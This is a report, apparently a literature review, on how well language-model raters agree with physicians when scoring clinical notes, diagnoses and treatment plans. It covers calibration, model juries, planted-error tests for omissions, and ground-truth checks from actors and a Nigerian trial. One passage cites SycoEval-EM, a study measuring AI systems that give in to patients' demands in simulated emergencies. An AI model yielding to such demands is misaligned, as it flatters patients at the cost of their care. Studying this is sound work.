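*Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between a model rater's and physicians' scores for AI-written intake notes on one dataset, depending on the scoring form. The physicians scored 150 notes, which three models had written about 50 cases. These correlations do not measure how harshly the model scored compared with the physicians.

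Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, used 823 segments of clinical encounters, 736 of them real, to test Hyperscribe, software that turns a recording of a visit into chart entries. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the work and employs or contracts several of the researchers. For each case, two clinicians and o3 each wrote a rubric, a weighted list of what a good note of that encounter should contain. A model then used all three rubrics to score the same ten AI-written notes.

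For the last three of the software's seven versions, the ranking from o3's rubric agreed with a clinician's ranking at least as well as two clinicians' rankings agreed with each other. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.42 to 0.46 between o3's rubric and a clinician, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rankings put about 71 of every 100 pairs of notes in the same order.

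These figures compare rubrics, because a model did all the scoring. They show that o3's rubrics and clinicians' rubrics reward similar things in a note, but not that a model and a clinician would rate the same note alike. The team also checked the scoring against clinicians' own choices. Each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, and the team accepted a rubric only if the model using it scored the best note above the worst in every run. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed. Discarding the rubrics that failed partly explains the median gap of 83% between best and worst notes.

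Lower agreement between clinicians also explains much of o3's apparent success. On the first four versions of the software, tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between o3 and clinicians. Then the software improved, the median note scored about 95%, and clinicians agreed less about which of ten good notes were better. o3's highest tau, 0.46, is still below the clinicians' lowest on the earlier notes, which varied more in quality. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect, but argue that it cannot explain why o3's agreement with clinicians rose while clinicians' agreement with each other fell.

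The same thing could happen at a well-run clinic, where a model could overtake physicians without becoming a better rater. Either way, a clinician's rubric costs about $29.50, compared with $0.02 for o3's.

### Answers to clinical questions

The other four tasks in the study by Buckley and colleagues involved answers to clinical cases. In two of them, the answers were lists of possible diagnoses, one for published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the other for real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The third task was diagnostic reasoning, scored on a 19-point form, and the fourth was management decisions in written cases. Across all the study's tasks, 11 physicians scored text by 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

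The table gives the share of scores that were close, followed by weighted kappa. Scores count as close if they differ by at most one point on the five-point diagnosis scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other forms.

| Task | Two physicians | Best proprietary model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case conferences | 92% (0.68) | GPT-5, 87% (0.65) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) |
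| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% (0.92) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% (0.80) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) |
| Management | 95% (0.90) | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% (0.88) | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) |
| Consultation notes | 77% (0.83) | Claude Opus 4.6, 82% (0.81) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) |
| Emergency diagnoses | 88% (0.66) | Claude Opus 4.6, 91% (0.77) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) |

No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks without further training. The best proprietary model for each task beat the physicians on three of the five tasks when measured by the share of close scores, but only on emergency diagnoses when measured by kappa. Models also differed widely on diagnostic reasoning, where Gemini gave close scores for 68% of answers, GPT-5 for 30% and Claude for 28%.

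Even these comparisons give the models an advantage. Buckley and colleagues compared physicians with each other, but compared each model with the score the physicians had settled on, or with their average if they had not settled on one. A settled or average score is less noisy than a single physician's score, so it is easier to match.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) presents MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 flashcard questions, each with short answers from five AI models. Ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect, with the flashcard's own answer in view. On average, a physician agreed more with the majority of the other nine (kappa 0.709) than with another individual physician (kappa 0.612).

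Nine models marked the same answers. GPT-5.4 Mini reached a kappa of 0.616 with the physicians' majority, which looks like physician-level marking when compared with 0.612 but is clearly below 0.709. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694, and 200 questions are too few to distinguish that from 0.709. The worst, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327. The team used only small or fast models and set them to reason as little as possible, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the largest models could do.

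### Correcting a model's harshness

A model can rank answers much as physicians do and still score them too harshly or too leniently. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, Claude gave case-conference diagnoses an average of 71%, compared with 88% from physicians, but gave emergency diagnoses 82%, compared with 78% from physicians. A correction that works for a model on one task could therefore make its scores worse on another. On diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5's scores averaged 15 points lower than physicians' scores, while Gemini's matched the physicians' average.

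In the South African study, the average of the three models' scores was 0.9 to 1.3 points below the panels' scores on a five-point scale. The average still had a rank correlation with the panels' scores of 0.68 for the main diagnosis and 0.52 for safety. Under the Nairobi threshold, a rater one point harsher than physicians would rate every note they scored 3 as an error, even if it ranked the notes in the same order as they did.

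Rouillard and colleagues corrected the model's scores using isotonic regression. This method replaces each model score with roughly the average score that panels gave in such cases, while ensuring that a higher model score never becomes a lower corrected one. They fitted the correction on four fifths of 330 scored diagnoses and tested it on the rest, rotating until every diagnosis had been tested. The correction eliminated the average gap between model and panel scores. For the main diagnosis, the typical error fell from 1.4 points to 1.0 and weighted kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.54.

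Rank correlation hardly changed, because this kind of correction cannot fix cases that are in the wrong order. The corrected scores are averages, so they will also tend to include too few 1s and 2s to count errors accurately.

Buckley and colleagues retrained the rater instead. They added a small set of weights to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba that a hospital can run on its own hardware, and trained those weights on physicians' scores. The result, PrecepTron, needed between 2 and 46 training cases per task. For diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised the share of close scores from 46% to 61%. By that measure, PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. For consultation notes, its weighted kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

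When most of the physicians' scores used for training are high, a model can learn to give the most common score and ignore the text. To prevent this, the team repeated the rarer low and middle scores in the training set. Without that step, average kappa over three training runs on consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51. Agreement within one point fell only from 79% to 77%, so a health system that monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

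Changing the prompt worked less well. Adding five scored examples to Qwen's prompt lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatic search for a better prompt lowered its agreement on management from 72% to 63%. Both results come from one mid-sized model, and larger models may make better use of examples.

Bokov and colleagues used prompts to calibrate a model to physicians' ratings. Six physicians scored AI-written second opinions on 110 published cases. For each of nine criteria, the team then searched for a short instruction that would bring the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, closest to the physicians' scores. They kept 30 of the cases out of the search to check the instructions.

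All three methods teach a model to agree with a particular panel. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits its physicians' preferences and biases. They also suggest that local physicians could use this to adapt a national standard to their own setting by scoring a small set of cases. For Nairobi, that would mean training on the ratings of Kenyan physicians.

### Juries of models

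Several teams have averaged the scores of different models or taken a vote, hoping to cancel out individual mistakes as a panel of physicians does. The gains have been small, apparently because models tend to make the same mistakes. In the South African study, eight diagnoses that the panel considered dangerous got a much safer score from at least one of the three models, and five of those eight got one from at least two. The average of all three models missed 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, while o3 alone missed 3.2%.

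A second set of specialist panels missed 16.7%, but they scored only 30 diagnoses, a minority of them dangerous, so this is weak evidence that the models are much safer than people. The reference standard was also imperfect. In one disputed case, the first panel had marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list.

Philipp and colleagues tested combinations of seven of their models. The best combination, a vote among five models, reached a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Averaging can reduce agreement with physicians when one model is much better than the others. On diagnostic reasoning, the mean score from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 was close to the physicians' score for 44% of answers, compared with 68% for Gemini alone.

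Li and colleagues view juries more favourably because the juries' agreement tended to be near the top of the range in their review, reaching 0.90 and 0.96 in two studies. But the material in those two studies was easy to score. One jury scored multiple-choice questions based on guidelines and the other scored items with explicit descriptions of each rating, so a single good model might have done as well.

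### Where models and clinicians part ways

Models agree best with clinicians on narrow questions whose answer is visible in the text. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency conversations and marked whether an AI system had given in to the patient's demands, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.936. The majority vote of three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast, reached 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other. Agreement on the same conversations was lower, with kappas of 0.874 and 0.771, when the question was whether the AI had refused appropriately, which requires a judgment of quality. The models approved more refusals than either physician did.

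The review by Li and colleagues shows a similar pattern across studies. Agreement was 0.89 when models checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries against patients' records, but 0.73 when they rated counselling responses on more subjective criteria. Small factual questions seem to help models in the same way that explicit criteria help physicians, but both may miss problems that the questions or criteria don't cover.

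Some criteria are hard for both models and physicians to rate consistently. In South Africa, the models' ranking was further from the panels' on the differential diagnosis (the list of alternatives considered) than on the main diagnosis. The same was true of the second panels, whose rank correlation was only 0.11 on the differential, compared with 0.40 on the main diagnosis. Low agreement between a model and physicians on such a criterion may be due more to the difficulty of rating it than to the model.

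The models themselves seem to judge uncertainty poorly. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four models judged whether AI answers to 50 items were suitably cautious when information was missing. All four models approved more answers than the stricter clinician did. Someone who compared the models only with each other could have mistaken this shared leniency for accuracy.

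Models also rarely decline to rate something. Philipp and colleagues allowed raters to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two best models, never abstained. A model that never abstained when rating visit notes would score even a visit that a general physician would pass to a specialist.

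The weakest agreement comes from two studies that Bokov and colleagues cite as a warning. In one, Williams and colleagues compared five models with clinicians on eleven criteria. Rouillard and colleagues report that the study concerned AI clinical support in Rwanda and that the best models matched experts on only four criteria. Some models were consistently too critical and others too lenient. The models did worse on text in Kinyarwanda than in English, and missed demographic biases that local doctors had spotted. Combining the models into a jury helped only a little.

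The other study, by Shi and colleagues, used real cases from several centres. Ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI raters. Both studies are closer to routine care than flashcards or published case conferences, and the Rwandan study is also close to Nairobi in location and setting. Their results deserve more weight than the median of 0.83 when a clinic network decides what to expect.

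### From AI-written text to visit notes

The high figures for AI-written text probably overstate how well models would rate clinicians' notes. In most of the studies, the rater had something to check the text against: the source notes for a summary, the flashcard's answer for a German question, or the specialists' diagnosis for a South African case. A physician or model reading a visit note usually has only what the clinician wrote. If the clinician missed a sign of pneumonia, a rater cannot detect the mistake from the note.

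AI-written test material also tends to vary more in quality, which makes it easier for raters to agree, as it did in Wisconsin. The South African panels scored diagnoses by 23 models, and the five models that answered the German questions were right between 18% and 66% of the time. Clinicians who work for one organisation, with the same training and guidelines, are likely to differ less.

Style is another difference, since models write fluent, complete sentences and the notes in Nairobi were short. To check whether PrecepTron had learned to reward AI style, Buckley and colleagues retrained it only on diagnostic-reasoning answers written by people. They found no evidence that the original version had. That is reassuring for a rater trained on a mixture of sources, but the check covered one task with a handful of cases. The people were also answering test cases for a study, and busy clinicians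 write less and leave out more of their reasoning.

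## Tests with known errors: what model and human reviewers miss

In a planted-error test, a researcher changes one fact in a correct note, gives the note to a reviewer and sees whether the reviewer notices. Because the researcher knows the right answer, the test can reveal errors that every rater misses, which measuring agreement between raters cannot do. Suppose 20 of 100 notes contain a wrong dose, 20 omit an allergy and 60 are sound. If a physician and a model both flag every wrong dose and nothing else, their kappa is 1, but each has missed half of the errors.

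The test measures sensitivity directly (here 50%), along with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound notes that a rater flags. Someone still has to decide which changes count as errors, because a missing allergy matters but a missing remark about the patient's holiday may not.

### False statements and omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted errors in notes of simulated and invented consultations. The team works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. A model audit of 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, so the team could not assume that clinicians' notes were correct. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the team used the audited list to repair the note.

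The main test used 495 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was an added or altered fact in 202 pairs and an omission in 293. The model raters saw the transcript as well as the note, so they had the information to find every error.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the rater scores the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half. One rater scored the flawed note lower in 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

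Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, all with the same GPT-family model and its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Some prompts asked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also asked whether anything important was missing. Depending on the design, the model answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it rated each note once or eight times. The table gives paired discrimination for both kinds of error, then the share of single notes flagged.

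| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Flagged, with omission | Flagged, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
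| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. These figures overstate how well the raters would do in practice, because a health system has no correct version of a note to compare with. On single notes, no design detected omissions at a tolerable false-alarm rate. With yes-or-no answers, asking about completeness raised the share of notes with omissions that the model flagged from about 10% to over 40%. But the new wording mostly made the model more likely to flag any note, as the share of correct notes flagged also rose, to about 32%.

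Omissions are harder for a model to detect than added statements because they leave no text in the note to compare with the transcript. They are even harder to detect when the note mentions the missing fact somewhere else. The best design scored 0.690 when the fact was completely gone from the note, but 0.526 when a second mention remained.

Fox and colleagues found the same gap between the two kinds of error in a second model. They ran two of the designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the better one scored 0.961 on added or altered facts and 0.683 on omissions. It flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of correct notes, a clear improvement on the GPT-family model. Letting the GPT-family model reason at length also helped, raising one design's score from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of omissions. Its detection of added and altered facts improved too, so the gap remained. Newer models may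 find more omissions, but a health system would have to test that.

Fox and colleagues also cite *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, by Dahlberg and colleagues. In that paper, a model rater responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications in three languages.

An important weakness of the results for omissions is that no independent clinicians have confirmed that the missing facts in the benchmark are documentation failures. For false statements, MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, provides an outside check. It is also closer to ordinary review because the rater has no transcript. On 300 MEDEC texts, the strongest of the eight designs found 51.3% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. MEDEC contains no omissions, so this test does not measure how many of those a model would find from the note alone.

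### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. They tested two ways of doing this.

The first splits the work into steps. A model lists the facts without seeing the note, another step grades their importance, and a third checks them against the note. Software flags the note if any critical fact is missing and shows which fact it is. The method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and cost about $0.45 a note.

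The second method puts the same procedure into one prompt and lets the model reason. It flagged 36.9% of the notes that had omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, and cost about $0.05 a note, but it returned only a score. It caught 58.9% of omissions graded critical, compared with 39.7% for the method that uses separate steps.

Checking a note against a list of expected facts can miss anything not on the list, such as a false statement. The method with separate steps scored 0.661 on added or altered facts, below all eight simpler designs, so it would need a second rater to look for false statements. The single prompt did not have this problem and scored 0.978.

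Both methods behaved differently on real notes from AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recording of the visit. Fox and colleagues tested them on 87 notes with verified omissions and 174 in which an earlier review had found no errors. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the earlier review had missed. Even so, a cut-off chosen on test notes poorly predicted how many real notes the methods would flag.

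Clinicians also leave things out on purpose. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in an audit of 50 AI-written drafts. Six physicians had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. A rater that flagged every missing fact would mark many sensible notes as faulty.

### Changes that should not affect the score

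Researchers can also change a note in ways that should not affect its score, such as rewording a sentence. If the score changes, the rater is responding to something other than quality. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of general tests for model raters, includes changes of layout, wording and length. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test for length bias that repeats sentences in a text, making it longer but no better. The same test would detect the imaginary rater that scores visit notes by counting words.

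How a change to a visit note should affect its score depends on what the rating form measures. Repeating the history should not change a score for quality of care, but it should lower a score for concise documentation. The researcher also needs to know how much scores vary when the note stays the same. In the eight designs that Fox and colleagues tested, the model gave the same verdict on the same note across runs 93.2% of the time, so a few different verdicts after rewording would be weak evidence that the rewording had an effect.

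There are few published results of this kind for model raters of visit notes. *EvalSense* (2026) supplies prompts for rewording clinical notes without changing the facts, and for making small or large changes to test results. The closest result is from *DongYuan* (2026), which tested a model rater of diagnostic answers in combined Chinese and Western medicine. The rater's scores were stable when the researchers paraphrased correct answers, but fell by 38.3% when they altered key medical facts, just short of the 40% drop they defined as strong discrimination. One safety score fell by 29.7% after subtle changes involving contraindications (reasons a patient should not have a treatment).

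Models that give clinical advice can be sensitive to wording and order, which is a reason to test model raters for the same fault. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), rewriting cases in colourful language lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on one triage task from 78.5% to 67.1%. The researchers counted only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. This excluded the roughly 9% to 27% of cases in which a change of tone had altered the clinicians' own verdict. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), researchers reordered blocks of sentences in notes about children with suspected appendicitis without changing the facts. Several models' diagnoses on the reordered notes were right only about half the time.

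### What human reviewers notice

Physicians miss many planted errors too, although omissions may not be especially hard for them. Fox and colleagues cite two studies. In one, by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of factual errors. In the other, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. These rates do not show whether physicians or models are better, because the tasks and texts differed.

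*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for people to spot because reviewers have to notice what is missing. Knowing what happened in the visit makes that easier. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at UC Davis Health in California check 356 AI drafts of notes on their own visits, usually on the same day. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of drafts and hallucinations (invented information) in 11.5%. One draft left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed, and the physician gave this error the highest severity rating.

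Blinded comparisons of AI-written and human-written notes show how reviewers weigh different faults. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 97 outpatient visits. For each visit, an AI scribe and a physician who had not been present each wrote a note from the recording and transcript. Two reviewers scored both notes on a modified PDQI-9 without knowing who had written them, and could check the notes against the recording and transcript.

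The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Yet they preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%, with no preference in the rest. AI notes scored higher for thoroughness and organisation, and lower for accuracy and succinctness. Average PDQI-9 scores were nearly equal, at 4.20 for AI notes and 4.25 for physicians' notes.

These totals show that reviewers can prefer one method of writing notes overall even when it produces more notes with hallucinations. A model rater that predicted those preferences well could therefore favour the less accurate method. The totals do not show whether reviewers preferred the notes in which they had found hallucinations.

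Most of the researchers worked for Suki, the scribe's maker, and only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, Suki's own researchers have argued that PDQI-9 scoring can miss invented doses and omitted details.

A larger set of AI scribes did worse in a Veterans Health Administration study. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes out of 50 on a version of the PDQI-9, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits.

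The gap between the scores of human and AI notes varied widely by visit in epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Human notes averaged 43.8 and AI notes 20.3 for a visit about back pain with loud background noise, compared with 42.2 and 34.8 for chest pain and 38.4 and 32.8 for heart failure. How well an average over the five visits represents real clinics therefore depends heavily on how often they are that noisy.

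HealthDay (2026) reported that AI notes also scored 1.23 points lower for thoroughness on the five-point scale, whereas Palm and colleagues had found them more thorough. The recordings may explain part of the difference. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, while the Veterans study deliberately included noise and a speaker wearing a mask. The Veterans study also covered 11 products, while Palm and colleagues tested one. Neither study measured the notes that normally enter a patient's record, because clinicians had not edited the AI drafts. The Hospitalist adds that the people in the Veterans study were not writing under the pressures of a real clinic.

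Neither study planted errors, so the hallucination rates include only what reviewers noticed. Such counts depend heavily on the reviewer. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Without a known set of errors to check against, the difference could mean that the clinicians missed errors, that the automated reviewer raised false alarms, or both.

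### A missing allergy

An invented note shows what a reviewer can learn without the recording:

> Woman, 34. Sore throat and fever for three days, no cough. Temperature 38.6 °C, pus on both tonsils, tender neck glands. Rapid strep test positive. Diagnosis: streptococcal tonsillitis. Plan: amoxicillin 500 mg twice daily for 10 days. Return if no better in three days.

Suppose the patient had told the clinician that penicillin once made her lips swell. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so if the note mentioned the reaction, a reviewer would mark the prescription as a dangerous error. If the clinician left it out, the treatment would fit the diagnosis and probably get a good score, so the omission would also hide the treatment error.

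From the note alone, a reviewer can see that the clinician recorded no allergy status, and can fairly mark the documentation down. But the same note could follow from four different visits:

| What happened | Was amoxicillin safe? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician asked, and the patient correctly said she had no allergies | Yes | The recording, if her answer was right |
| The patient reported the allergy, and the clinician prescribed amoxicillin anyway | No | The recording |
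| Nobody mentioned allergies, and the patient had none | Yes, by luck | The recording for the missing question, the patient for the rest |
| Nobody mentioned allergies, and the patient had one | No | The recording for the missing question, the patient for the rest |

Since the note is identical in all four cases, no physician or model could tell the cases apart by reading it, and paired discrimination would be exactly 0.5 whatever the prompt. A checklist would help a rater notice that the allergy status is missing, but it would not help them judge whether the prescription was dangerous.

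If the clinician or an AI scribe had wrongly added "no known drug allergies", the note would look more complete and might get a higher score. A rater with the recording could catch the contradiction if the patient had mentioned her reaction. If she had not, the reviewer would have to ask her or check her earlier records.

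## Checking rated notes against patients, tests and outcomes

Researchers have looked for what notes leave out by sending actors with scripted illnesses to clinics, having a second physician examine the same patients, running laboratory tests and telephoning patients afterwards. Each method gives a reference standard from outside the note, which researchers can use to test whether notes rated higher by a physician or a language model reflect better care.

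### Actors with scripted illnesses

A standardised patient is a trained actor who visits a clinic and describes the symptoms of a known illness. Because researchers wrote the case, they know what the clinician should have asked, found and prescribed. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), unannounced actors presented eight cases to each of 20 physicians at two US veterans' medical centres. The researchers scored every visit twice against the same criteria, once from the actor's report and once from the medical record.

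Physicians met 76.2% of the criteria according to the actors, but 65.6% according to the records. The physicians' written answers to the same cases scored 71.0%, which was closer to the actors' reports than the visit records were. UCSF (2004) reported a similar gap from a larger study at four sites, with 73% from actors and 63% from records.

If the records contained nothing false, the physicians at the veterans' centres wrote down about 86% of what they did right (65.6 / 76.2). A tool that got them to write down the rest would raise their record scores by more than ten points without changing any patient's care.

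Omissions from notes can distort a comparison of two groups of clinicians when one group has a tool that prompts for fuller notes, as decision-support models do. That group's ratings can rise because its clinicians did more for patients, or because they recorded more of what they were already doing. Omissions would not affect the comparison if they were equal in every note.

### Two plans for each patient in Nigeria

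*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision-support model at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The clinicians were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often work where no physician is available. A health worker saw each patient and wrote a note with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The model read the note and returned advice, and the health worker then revised the plan or kept it.

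An on-site physician then independently examined and treated the same patient. Nobody carried out the health workers' plans. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician reviewed the patient's test results and rated the health worker's two plans, which appeared in random order with no label showing which came first.

The AEA RCT Registry's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025) lists the adviser as OpenAI's o1-mini, but *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) gives it as GPT-4. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

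Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after getting the model's advice, and in 95% of visits they reported that it had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians found a treatment error in 64.2% of the first plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans (standard error 1.6 points). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2.

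This was one of four primary outcomes that Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) had set in advance in an analysis plan. The others were severe errors, which of the two plans would lose the patient less healthy time, and whether treatment matched the test results. All four moved slightly in the model's favour, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Bias against AI is an unlikely explanation. Physicians who guessed which plan was the revised one were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. But they tended to rate a plan more favourably when they believed the model had helped with it, and adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

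### Academic reviewers and on-site physicians

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic physicians in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, to rate the plans for 59 of the patients. Two of them rated each case without meeting the patient. According to the World Bank's *Replication Package for Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, they did this in September and October 2025, at least three months after the visits.

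The table shows the percentage-point change from first to revised plans, with first-plan levels in brackets. The last row is the share of cases in which reviewers thought the revised plan would do less harm, minus the share in which they thought the first plan would do less harm.

| Rating | On-site physicians, 450 patients | On-site physicians, 59 selected patients | Academic reviewers, same 59 patients |
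|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | −0.9 (64.2%) | −3.6 (93.2%) | −15.8 (63.4%) |
| Short-term harm | −1.8 (52.4%) | −5.0 (90.5%) | −12.5 (50.0%) |
| Long-term harm | −0.9 (8.6%) | −6.5 (47.1%) | −8.4 (20.1%) |
| Preference for revised plan | +2.8 | −7.1 | +25.4 |

Only the academic reviewers' changes were statistically significant. If Abaluck and colleagues had relied only on those reviewers, as most evaluations of decision support do, they would have reported a clear success.

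The difference between the two groups is less certain than it looks in the table. If their sampling errors are independent, the 12-point gap on treatment errors has a margin of error of about 13 points. The gap on preference is about 33 points with a margin of 27, which is stronger evidence that the groups disagreed.

The 59 cases were also unusual. Abaluck and colleagues chose them because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The academics' 15.8 points therefore cannot be used as an estimate for ordinary patients, and nobody knows what the academics would have found in the other 391 cases.

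Agreement on individual plans was low. The on-site physician's kappas with the two academics were 0.055 and 0.025 for short-term harm, and 0.277 and 0.321 for long-term harm. Much of the disagreement on short-term harm arose because on-site physicians were harsher. They expected it from about 90% of first plans, while academics expected it from about 50%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have been much above 0.2 even if both groups had ranked the plans in the same order.

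The academics first read the on-site physicians' notes and reported serious errors in only two of the 59 encounters. They also had the test results, so they had more information than a quality reviewer who sees only the treating clinician's note.

In a manual review, Abaluck and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to act on it, and the academics expected much more benefit from the extra care than the on-site physicians did.

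Abaluck and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the on-site physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have had good reason to expect little from more aggressive treatment. They might have thought that high blood pressure was unrelated to the patient's complaint, that the patient did not see it as a priority, or that treatment would not work.

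Nobody carried out the revised plans or measured the patients' blood pressure afterwards, so the study cannot show which reading is right. Note review may have detected a real benefit that the physicians in the clinic undervalued, or it may have given credit for care that would have looked good in the record but done little for the patient.

Another reason the on-site physicians are an imperfect standard is that they were told to judge each plan against their own diagnosis, so a health worker who got the diagnosis right when the physician got it wrong would receive a worse rating. The question about errors was also coarse, because a plan that started with two mistakes still counted as an error if the model helped to remove only one. But this can't fully explain the physicians' ratings, since they also saw little difference in harm when they compared the two plans directly.

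### GPT-5 as the rater

Abaluck and colleagues repeated the harm ratings with GPT-5 in place of the on-site physician. In GPT-5's ratings, short-term harm was 1.1 points lower in the revised plans and long-term harm was 2.0 points lower, but neither change was statistically significant. The ratings from physicians who had examined the patients led to the same conclusion about the effect of the advice.

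GPT-5 predicted short-term harm from 95.9% of first plans, while the physicians predicted it from 52.4%. For long-term harm, the figures were 57.2% and 8.6%. A health system that used GPT-5 to estimate how often its patients were at risk would therefore have reported much higher rates than one that relied on the physicians' ratings.

A rater this harsh can also miss an improvement. If it marks almost every first plan as harmful, a revised plan counts as better only if it becomes almost faultless. The long-term ratings left more room to show improvement, but they covered only 376 patients because GPT-5's answer was unclear for the rest. Their margin of error was about 5 points either way.

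Abaluck and colleagues do not report what information GPT-5 was given. The World Bank package describes the files only as model evaluations of the health workers' first and revised notes. If GPT-5 had only those notes, its result suggests that a model rating notes alone does not necessarily favor those revised on another model's advice. If it also had the on-site physician's note and the test results, its agreement with the physician is less surprising and is weak evidence about ordinary note review.

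GPT-5's published ratings cover the main sample, while the academics rated only the 59 selected cases, so the result also does not show that GPT-5 disagreed with the academics.

### What the laboratory tests found

Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients who had relevant symptoms and were in a group for which testing was practical. They offered the anaemia test only to adults, for example, because it needed blood from a vein. Abaluck and colleagues counted eligible patients without symptoms as free of the condition unless a physician's test showed otherwise.

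The table shows how many patients each plan would have tested, leaving out those whose results were missing.

| Condition | Patients | First plan | Revised plan | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 with it | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| | 560 without it | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 with it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | 339 without it | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia | 49 with it | 4 | 5 | 4 |
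| | 400 without it | 37 | 60 | 16 |

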